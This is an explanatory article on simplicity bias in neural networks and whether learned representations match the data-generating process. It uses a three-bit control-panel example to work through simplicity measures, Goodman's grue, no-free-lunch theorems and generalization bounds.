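# Simplicity bias and truth: whether learned representations match the process behind the data

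## What are learned representations, ground truth and simplicity bias?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a machine learning system to learn a simple rule when many rules would fit its examples equally well. Most research on it concerns neural networks, which are programs built from layers of small arithmetic units. An automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe the bias as "a well-documented tendency to favor simple functions over complex ones".

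Researchers often use this tendency to explain why networks do well on examples outside their training data. A stronger claim is that if the world follows fairly simple rules, networks that find simple rules may find the world's actual rules and encode the same quantities that produced the data. But a network can do well on new data without encoding those quantities, and vice versa.

### Data, models and errors

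A data-generating process is whatever in the world produced a data set's inputs and labels, including quantities that nobody recorded. "Ground truth" means this process, or whichever part of it a model is supposed to capture. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) use z for the latent variables, which nobody observes directly, such as an object's position, velocity or colour. An unknown process g turns these into observations, x = g(z), much as a camera turns a scene into an image. The process can scramble the variables, since a small change in one object's position may alter thousands of pixels at once.

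*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the terms used to describe models for philosophers. An instance is an input, such as one small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images. A label is the right answer for that input, here one of ten classes such as "frog" or "truck". A model is a function h from all possible instances to labels. A learning algorithm takes a finite sample of labelled instances, the training data, and returns a model. In a neural network, each setting of the weights determines one such function. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

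A model's training error is the share of the training data that it gets wrong. What people care about is its true error, the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) coming from the same distribution as the training data.

The difference between the two is the generalization gap. Nobody can calculate the true error because the distribution is unknown, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the error on labelled test examples held back from training. This works only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A good test score is therefore evidence that the model does well on that distribution, but not on inputs the distribution never produces.

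### What lies between input and output

A network processes an input in stages, and its representation of the input is the set of numbers its units take on at some middle stage. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as a function that assigns a list of numbers, called a feature vector, to each input. Klindt and colleagues call this function f. Ideally, f undoes g, so that f(g(z)) is z or some simple transformation of it.

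*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a two-part criterion from the philosophy of neuroscience for when activity inside a network represents something. An observer must be able to decode the content reliably from the activity, and changing the activity must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. Decoding alone is not enough, because a layer can carry information that no later layer uses.

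A function specifies the output for each input but not the steps in between, so two networks can compute the same function using different representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) discusses a standard example, "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is on. One network might first compute "at least one is on" and "both are on", and answer yes if the former holds without the latter. Another might compute "only the left bit is on" and "only the right bit is on", and answer yes if either holds. Their outputs agree on all four inputs, but the first network gives the same internal code to 01 and 10, while the second gives the same code to 00 and 11. Each code loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be translated into the other.

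Algebra also shows this freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study two-layer linear networks, where the hidden representation of an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. But the change can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden representation. They also prove that low error on new data does not by itself force such a network's hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task.

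### Three ways of matching the truth

So the claim that a model has captured the truth may mean that it has the right outputs, the right function, or the right variables. A model has the right outputs if it answers correctly on the training distribution, including on new examples from it. It has the right function if it answers correctly on all possible inputs, including those the training distribution never produces. It has the right variables if its internal quantities correspond to those in the data-generating process.

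A toy example with three bits shows the difference between these concepts. Bit 1 records whether a switch on a control panel is up, bit 2 whether the pilot light beside it glows, and bit 3 whether it is daytime. The label is whether a motor runs, which depends only on the switch. The pilot light worked perfectly during data collection, so bits 1 and 2 agree in every training example.

Three bits make eight possible inputs, and training covers four of them. A function that fits the data must give the correct label on those four and may do anything at all on the rest, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit perfectly. Four of the sixteen look like this:

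| Bits 1, 2, 3 | In training? | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bits 1 and 2 both on | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Label = bit 1" and "label = bit 2" are equally simple by any measure that treats the bits alike, but they disagree on every unseen input. If training ends in "label = bit 2", the model would score perfectly on a test set of any size from the same distribution, even though it computes the wrong function. Once the bulb burns out, the model is wrong whenever the switch is up.

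Now suppose training ends in "label = bit 1", which is correct on all eight inputs. Networks that learn this rule can still differ internally. One may have a hidden unit that copies the switch. In another, the hidden layer may hold only bit 3 and a second value, which is on when bits 1 and 3 differ. A later layer can recover the switch from these: at night the motor runs if the second value is on, and by day it runs if that value is off. The two networks always give the same answers, but the second value represents whether the switch and daylight bits differ, which plays no part in how the motor works.

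Whether that second, scrambled network has the right variables depends on how strict the definition is. Its two hidden values together determine bit 1, but no weighted sum of them yields bit 1. Klindt and colleagues count a representation as a faithful map of the world only if it is a linear function of the true latent variables, so this one does not qualify. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives a looser definition for world models, the networks an agent uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. A model is faithful under this definition if different states of the environment always have different internal codes, and if predicting the next code gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding its new state. The scrambled network gives each combination of bits 1 and 3 a different code, so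 it would meet the first condition for those two bits.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that the gap between performance and faithful internals extends beyond toy logic problems. They tested three well-known world models on simple simulated control problems such as swinging up a pendulum. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards while their internal predictions drifted away from the real course of events within a few steps. They then removed the components of TD-MPC2 that were trained on reward and planned with its internal dynamics alone. For the versions trained from images, performance dropped sharply on two of the three problems, so the removed components had been compensating for a poor model of the physics. A planner can also have the right variables and still perform badly. When they gave one a perfect encoding of the state but added noise to its predictions, the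 state remained perfectly decodable while the rewards fell.

### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner with no preference among the sixteen functions can only choose one at random. For each unseen input, eight of the functions output 0 and eight output 1, so the learner is right half the time. More data from the same four inputs would not help. To do better than chance, the learner needs something other than the examples. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this observation.

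That extra ingredient is inductive bias. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and widen it to include any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects. A bias can restrict the options, as when an algorithm considers only straight-line boundaries between classes, or it can favor some hypotheses without ruling out the others. Every learning method needs inductive bias, including deep networks, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses.

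Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward individual functions that are simple by some stated measure, such as the length of their shortest description. It differs from a limit on capacity, which concerns how flexibly a whole class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class with low capacity can consist entirely of complicated functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) treats simplicity bias as one of many inductive biases that networks probably have.

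In the control panel example, a preference for simplicity rules out more complex functions but doesn't favor bit 1 over bit 2, because they are equally simple and both match the label on every training input. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, analysed data of this kind, with part of the input space missing from training. They write bits as +1 and −1 and functions as polynomials in the bits. They proved that, for some simplified types of network, training arrives at the fit with the least weight on high-degree terms. In experiments, Transformers, the architecture behind language models, tended to do the same. For the panel, that fit is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals the label on every training input. On every unseen input the two bits cancel, so it gives 0, halfway between yes and no.

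Real features are seldom so evenly matched. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built an image version of the panel, a training set of simple shapes in which colour, shape and other cues such as size each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested networks on images where the cues disagreed. In all three kinds of network they tried, predictions matched colour far more often than any other cue, and in two of the three the other cues scored no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to colour being the simplest cue to describe. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found a similar imbalance inside networks. When two features predicted the label equally well, one was always much easier to decode from the trained network than the other, and the less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before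 training.

Whether the simpler rule is correct depends on the process that produced the data. Suppose the motor had run whenever at least two of the three bits were on. The training data would have been identical, but a learner that settled on either single bit would have been wrong on half of the unseen inputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) argues more generally that a bias towards simplicity helps only if functions that are simple in a similar sense describe the data, and that it probably hurts on more random data.

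This leaves two questions about simplicity bias. The first is whether networks do well on new data because they favour simple functions, and why that preference suits the data. The second is what simplicity bias lets us infer about a model's internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that better performance brings better representations, which it calls "representational optimism". Huh and colleagues, by contrast, conjecture that as networks grow they converge on a shared representation of the reality behind their data. Simplicity bias is relevant to this dispute only if a preference among functions also constrains the variables that compute them.

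## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another?

In the control panel example, "label = bit 1" and "label = bit 2" were equally simple because each rule copies one of the bits that the panel displays. Displaying the same information in another form could have made either rule simpler than the other. The motor runs the same way whatever the panel displays, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that simple rules are true. Most of the measures researchers use for a function's simplicity also depend on how the information is represented, and they disagree with one another.

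### Measures of a single function

The most familiar measure of simplicity is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a formula. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two and a quadratic curve has three, so the line counts as simpler. A neural network's parameters are its weights, but every function that a given network can compute uses the same number of weights, so this measure can't rank those functions.

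Weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it measures how large the weights are. Functions with a low norm tend to change gradually as their inputs change, just as a line with a small weight has a shallow slope, but they do not always have the shortest formula. On the panel, copying bit 1 and averaging bits 1 and 2 both fit the training data perfectly. With bits written as +1 and −1, copying takes weights of 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1. Averaging takes two weights of ½, whose squares add up to ½, so it has the lower norm even though its formula is longer.

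A function is smooth if small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, has proposed that a learner should pick the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, though the proposal does not specify a notion of smoothness. One common choice is frequency. Mathematicians can break a function into waves, and a function built mostly from slow waves counts as simple, so sin(x) is simpler than sin(100x). For inputs made of bits, the counterpart of frequency is the degree of a polynomial term, which is the number of bits it multiplies together.

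Sensitivity is another measure for functions of bits. Flip each input bit in turn, count how many of the flips change the output, and average the count over all inputs. A function is simple by this measure if few flips matter. Here are some functions of three bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits 1 and 2 both on | 1 | 2 |
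| Majority of the three | 1.5 | 3 |
| Parity (an odd number of bits on) | 3 | 3 |

The rule "bits 1 and 2 are both on" has the same sensitivity as "bit 1 is on" but a higher degree. Majority and parity have the same degree, but parity is twice as sensitive.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, so a good code can shorten it only by a fixed proportion.

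Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. In its basic form, it selects the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the description of H and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when encoded with the help of H. A poor fit makes the second term larger because the encoding must include all of the hypothesis's errors.

Kolmogorov complexity uses a general-purpose programming language as the code. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program generates them. Such strings are rare, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe more. The measure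 also applies to a function of bits if its outputs are listed in a fixed order. With inputs ordered from 000 to 111, "bit 1" becomes 00001111 and "majority" becomes 00010111.

No program can compute K for every string, so researchers compress the string with a program such as gzip and use the length of the output as an estimate.

Description length and sensitivity can rank two functions in opposite orders. Among functions of 20 bits, which have about a million possible inputs, parity needs one line of code but has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input bit changes the output. A function that is 0 everywhere except at 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has an average sensitivity of about 0.04, because flipping a bit almost never changes its output. But writing it down means listing the exceptions, which takes about 11,000 bits.

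### Capacity, a measure of a class

For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure of a class's capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, straight-line boundaries in a plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can produce all eight labellings. They cannot shatter any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

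A hypothesis class can have few parameters and still have high capacity. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses the standard example, the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension.

To see why, suppose we label a point 1 where the curve is above zero and 0 where it is below, and we want the labels 1, 0, 1 for three points at x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting α = 101π produces them, because αx is then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sine is positive, negative and positive. The digits of 101 encode the labels, with 0 standing for a label of 1 and 1 for a label of 0. The final 1 is always there. To its left, the 0 encodes the first point's label, the 1 encodes the second's, and an implied leading 0 encodes the third's. Further points at 0.0001 and beyond just need more digits, so any labelling of any number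 of such points has an α that produces it. Counting bits would have revealed this complexity, since a thousand labels need an α with about a thousand digits.

Two formulas with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility. Grünwald describes two models of how bright a light of intensity x appears, Stevens's y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens's model fitted better 67% of the time, even though the data came from Fechner's.

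A class of functions can have low capacity even if every function in it is complex. A class made up only of functions with short descriptions must be small, because there are few short descriptions, but a small class can also consist entirely of functions with long ones. Suppose we choose the million outputs of a 20-bit function by tossing coins, then make a second function the same way. Each almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe. Yet the class containing only these two has a VC dimension of at most 1, because shattering two inputs takes four functions. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that simplicity's role in arguments from capacity was "only incidental", because what mattered was the number of hypotheses. The main theorems about Occam's razor in machine learning concern capacity, so they do not by themselves favour simple functions.

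Capacity has one clear advantage over measures of single functions. As Sterkenburg points out, it depends on which labellings a class of functions can produce, not on how we write those functions down.

### How the encoding decides which rule is simple

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the control panel. One light, u, still shows the switch (bit 1). The other, v, now comes on when the switch and the pilot light (bit 2) disagree, so v = bit 1 XOR bit 2. The panel still carries the same information, since bit 2 can be recovered as u XOR v. But the two rules no longer look alike, because "label = bit 1" becomes "label = u", while "label = bit 2" becomes "label = u XOR v".

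The engineer could equally have kept the pilot light and dropped the switch. If we call the pilot light s and keep v as before, bit 2 becomes the short rule and bit 1 the compound one.

| What the panel displays | "Label = bit 1" | "Label = bit 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 and bit 2 | bit 1 | bit 2 |
| u (bit 1) and v (bit 1 XOR bit 2) | u | u XOR v |
| s (bit 2) and v (bit 1 XOR bit 2) | s XOR v | s |

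The motor, the training examples and the two functions are the same in every row, but sensitivity and degree change along with description length. In the second row, "label = bit 2" has a sensitivity of 2 and a degree of 2, while both were 1 on the original panel. Weight norm similarly depends on the units of the inputs. If a data set records lengths in metres instead of centimetres, the same function needs a weight 100 times as large.

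The choice of display can decide whether a learner finds the truth. A learner that strictly followed the low-degree bias that Abbe and colleagues found would average bits 1 and 2 on the original panel. It would choose u when given u and v, and be right on all eight inputs, but when given s and v it would choose s and be wrong on every input it had not seen.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in the 1940s, using emeralds. If every emerald anyone has observed is green, it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined the word "grue". According to *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, an object is grue if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not been. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the second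 implies that the next emerald will be blue.

Grue has the same structure as the rebuilt panel. One bit records whether an object is green or blue, and another is on if the object is still unobserved. Grue is the XOR of the two, just as bit 2 is u XOR v. The "unobserved" bit has been off in every case so far, just as v was off throughout training.

Which concepts seem artificial depends on the concepts a person starts with. Grue can seem artificial to us because its definition mentions when someone observed the object. But a person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, green if not) would define "green" as "grue if observed, bleen if not", and would find green artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that tying a concept to a time need not disqualify it. For example, cosmologists can make good use of "occurring within 30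 milliseconds of the big bang".

Goodman's own answer was that only habit favours green. He wrote that regularities "are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, he thought that nothing about familiar predicates such as "green" makes them inherently better than possible alternatives such as "grue". The familiar ones are just more "entrenched", because people have used them more in the past.

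Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal computer. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers a string that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a "gruesome" universal computer that has the switch from zeros to ones as a basic operation, which would make the second program shorter.

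### The invariance theorem

The standard response is a theorem that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

To prove this, suppose the shortest Java program for x is 500 bits long. A LISP program that translates Java can print x when given those 500 bits. The total length is 500 bits plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite bound, and C is the length of the longer translator.

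If C is 10,000 bits and a string takes a billion bits to describe, the choice of language hardly affects the total. Because this holds only for very long strings, Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and add that stating one particular string's complexity as a number means little.

Comparing two hypotheses is harder still. Suppose rule A is shorter than rule B by g bits in one language. In another language, A may be up to C bits longer and B up to C bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees that A remains shorter only if g is greater than 2C. The rules for the control panel take a few bits each, while a translator between programming languages takes thousands, so the theorem doesn't determine which rule is simpler.

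Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Both rules fit every training example, so neither needs extra bits to correct errors, and the difference in bits between them stays the same.

It also matters whether the languages are chosen before or after the sequence. *Solomonoff induction* explains that if two languages are fixed first, the sequence's complexities per bit in those languages converge as it grows. If the languages are chosen afterwards, the complexities can differ by any amount, because one can always design a language that has a one-symbol name for that sequence.

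### Are some languages better than others?

Few people take gruesome computers seriously in practice, and one good reason is that universal languages are special. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* takes the invariance theorem to suggest that Kolmogorov complexity is an intrinsic property of a string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) argues further that no physical system could yield a smaller measure of complexity. However, this holds only up to a constant. It rules out a language that gives shorter descriptions than all others for every long string, but it doesn't settle which of two hypotheses is simpler when their complexities are close.

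David Lewis and other philosophers have argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that green is natural but grue is not. If so, a good language would have short words for the natural properties. But a learner would have to know which properties are natural before it could use them to learn. The idea also doesn't help with the panel, where a switch being up and a bulb glowing seem about equally natural.

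Shared hardware offers a more practical defence. A device that detects grue needs a clock to track the date, but one that detects green doesn't. Programming languages are also alike in that they all have short ways to express repetition, and none has a built-in command for ten zeros followed by ones. Among languages that people actually use, the constants for translating between them are probably modest, so large differences in complexity should survive translation, though small ones may not. For example, real control panels often measure v directly, with a warning light that comes on when two readings disagree.

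Practical compressors offer a rough test of which of two strings is simpler. Grünwald and Vitányi note that, for many compressors, the compressed length is close to the Kolmogorov complexity for most strings of interest. If several compressors with different designs rank two strings the same way, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one compressor. But different compressors can miss the same patterns. Most look for repeated passages and uneven frequencies, so they would miss the rule behind the digits of π and fail to compress them. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that any measure we can compute efficiently depends on a chosen set of description methods and "can make no claims to objectivity or absoluteness".

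Grünwald's tutorial gives a different answer to the charge that codes are arbitrary. The refined version of Rissanen's principle assigns each class of hypotheses a single code, designed to do as well as possible in the worst case, and the resulting complexity doesn't depend on how the class is parametrized. This explains why Stevens's model counts as more complex than Fechner's. But this measure, like the VC dimension, applies to whole classes, so it can't be used to determine which of two functions in the same class is simpler.

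A neural network's architecture, input format and training procedure together determine which functions it tends to learn. Experiments can measure this tendency, so there is no need to find the one correct language. Whether those functions suit the world is a separate question. Sterkenburg and colleagues treat the choice of language as part of the inductive bias, so anyone who credits a network's success to its preference for low-norm functions must also explain why a low norm in that particular parametrization should be associated with being right.

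## What do the theorems about Occam's razor prove?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. None of the theorems that seem to justify it as a guide to truth proves that the simplest rule that fits the data is probably the rule that generated them. Most of these theorems concern prediction rather than truth, and some work just as well for complicated hypotheses.

### No free lunch

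On the control panel, a learner with no preference among the sixteen functions was right on half of the unseen inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, extend this to learners that do have preferences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Three days allow 2³ = 8 histories. A prediction rule needs an answer for each of the seven pasts it could face (one before the first breakfast, two after it and four after the second), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. Across the eight histories, a rule that predicts the same as yesterday therefore does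 no better than a rule that predicts the opposite.

Wolpert's theorem is about a learner's error on inputs outside its training data. For yes-or-no labels, every learner's error averages exactly ½ over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem leaves out the training inputs because a learner shouldn't get credit for reproducing its training set.

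The average gives every possible labelling equal weight, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies this as the crucial step in the argument. Equal weights make each unseen label a fair coin toss, however many examples have come before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorem in effect assumes a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert thought that anyone who rejects equal weights must justify some other weighting, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified equal weights.

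They defend a weaker conclusion that does not depend on any weighting, which is that for every algorithm that turns data into a hypothesis, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For any learner, there is then a labelling on which its expected error is at least a quarter, even though another learner would make no errors.

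No proof can show that simpler hypotheses predict better in every possible world. Sterkenburg recounts that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. A theorem in favour of simplicity therefore needs some further input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard algorithms already take one, a class of hypotheses, along with the data. A theorem can then show that the algorithm does well relative to that class.

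### Uniform convergence and structural risk minimization

The simplest such algorithm is empirical risk minimization, which returns the hypothesis in the class with the lowest training error. It can fail when the class is large, because some hypothesis may fit the training data by luck. If the labels that 1,000 hypotheses give to ten examples are chosen by coin toss, there is a 62% chance that at least one hypothesis gets all ten right. That hypothesis would still be right only half the time on new examples.

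Uniform convergence is the property that rules this out. A class has it if, given enough training examples, the training error of every hypothesis in the class is probably close to its true error, for all of them at once. The theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from a single distribution, but that distribution can be anything. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, for yes-or-no labels, a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To bring the two errors within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to

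(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

A class with a hundred times the VC dimension may therefore need about a hundred times as many examples. This is a reason to prefer low-capacity classes, but only because they keep the generalization gap small. Such a class might not contain a good hypothesis. If it contains only straight-line boundaries and the true boundary is a circle, the learner will find nearly the best line, and the high training error will show that even this line is poor.

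Sterkenburg builds a qualified defence of Occam's razor on this theorem. People who want a guarantee that they will learn have to express what they already know as a class of low capacity, because only such classes come with it. If their knowledge leaves too many options open, the argument doesn't require them to pretend to know more, but they have to do without the guarantee.

In Vapnik's structural risk minimization, the user lists several classes in advance instead of committing to one, such as polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2, 3 and up to some limit, and divides the permitted failure probability δ among them. Each class then has its own bound on the generalization gap, and the bound is larger for classes of higher capacity. The algorithm returns the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and bound. It therefore chooses a worse-fitting hypothesis from a simpler class if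 the bound falls by more than the training error rises.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that trading fit for simplicity can make sense even if the world doesn't tend to be simple, contrary to what some philosophers think, because the derivation never assumes that it does. The algorithm minimizes an upper limit on its error, and the limit is valid whether or not the simpler classes contain better hypotheses. Sterkenburg therefore defends the trade-off as a means to low error. The strength of the guarantee depends partly on luck, though, because it is weak unless one of the low-capacity classes happens to fit the data well.

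### The description-length bound

We can take the idea further and treat each hypothesis as a class of its own. Before seeing any data, we give every hypothesis h a codeword of L(h) bits, making sure that no codeword is the beginning of another. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

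The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. If we choose a single hypothesis in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). We allow each hypothesis h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this and solving for ε gives the square root above. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 because no codeword begins another, so the chance that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most δ.

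With δ = 0.05, the square root has these values:

| Codeword length in bits | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

A penalty of 0.59 makes the bound useless (researchers call it "vacuous") for yes-or-no labels, since tossing a coin already achieves an error of 0.5.

Suppose a rule with a 100-bit codeword gets 10% of the training examples wrong, and a rule with a 1,000-bit codeword gets 2% wrong. With 10,000 examples, the upper bounds on their true error rates are 0.16 and 0.21, so the short rule has the better guarantee. With 100,000 examples, the bounds are 0.12 and 0.08, so the long rule does. The order changes because the bound's penalty for a long codeword shrinks as the number of examples grows.

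This result doesn't prove Occam's razor, although Blumer and colleagues presented a related theorem as a proof of it in 1987. L(h) is only the length of a codeword that we chose, and nothing in the proof connects it with the complexity of h. A function that assigns a coin-toss output to each 20-bit input takes about a million bits to write out, but we can give it the one-bit codeword 0 if we put a 1 in front of every other hypothesis's codeword. If this function then fits 10,000 training examples perfectly, we can be 95% confident that its true error is below 1.4%, just as we could for a simple function with a one-bit codeword.

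This confidence would be reasonable, because a function we picked beforehand would almost never match 10,000 labels by luck. The guarantee comes from committing to the codebook before seeing the data. Daniel Herrmann made the same point with his "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small classes of complex hypotheses and gets a similar guarantee.

Few codewords are short, so giving one to a function is a bet that the function will fit the data. Giving the short codewords to short programs is a bet that short programs will fit. If the bet fails, the theorem still holds, but its bound will be too loose to be useful.

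The bound also can't be used to distinguish a true rule from a false one that makes the same predictions on the training distribution, as "label = bit 1" and "label = bit 2" do on the control panel. The 95% means that at most one training sample in twenty would make the bound fail, not that a rule has a 95% chance of being true.

### Compression bounds for large models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the codebook with a prior, a probability distribution P over hypotheses that the user fixes before seeing the data. The learner can return a distribution Q over hypotheses, and the penalty grows with the divergence of Q from P. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is again L(h) ln 2 when P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). So anyone who can describe a trained network in few bits, using a scheme fixed in advance, has a guarantee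 about its error.

Listing a network's weights takes far too many bits. A model with a billion weights at 32 bits each needs 32 billion bits, or 1.6 bits per token if it trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Rounding each weight to 4 bits, the basis of the previous best bounds, reduces this to 0.2 bits per token.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a shorter description of a model by recording how to train it instead of recording its weights. They use two models, a "teacher" that trains on real data and a "student" that they want to describe. At each step, the student generates many numbered batches of text from a known random seed. A selection rule picks one batch so that it looks like a sample from the teacher, and the student trains on it. The code consists only of the numbers of the chosen batches. Anyone who has these numbers, the seed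 and the starting weights can repeat the training and get exactly the same student. When the two models nearly agree, almost any batch is suitable, so recording its number takes few bits.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, this code needs about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per token. It gave the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights, though the bounds cover only the student, not the teacher. The bounds improved as the models grew, and larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones with the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues applied the bound to a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it was tightest after about one pass and then worsened, which suggests that the model was beginning to memorize.

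Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds for a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained one copy in the usual way, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting only a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy, and its changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the second copy's measured accuracy.

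These guarantees are useful, but they involve an unusual kind of simplicity. The code of Zhu and colleagues describes only the changes to Qwen3.5-4B and treats everything the model had already learned as part of the codebook. The function therefore has a short description only relative to one particular model with 4 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues also caution that their bounds apply only when new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A guarantee for a different distribution requires labelled examples from it and no longer depends on description length.

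### Solomonoff prediction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious theory, which some advocates say "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Solomonoff's method combines many predictors instead of choosing one. If predictor i assigns probability μᵢ(x) to a sequence x, the mixture assigns it

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x),

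where the weights w(i) are positive and add up to at most 1. As bits arrive, the predictors that gave them high probabilities gain weight.

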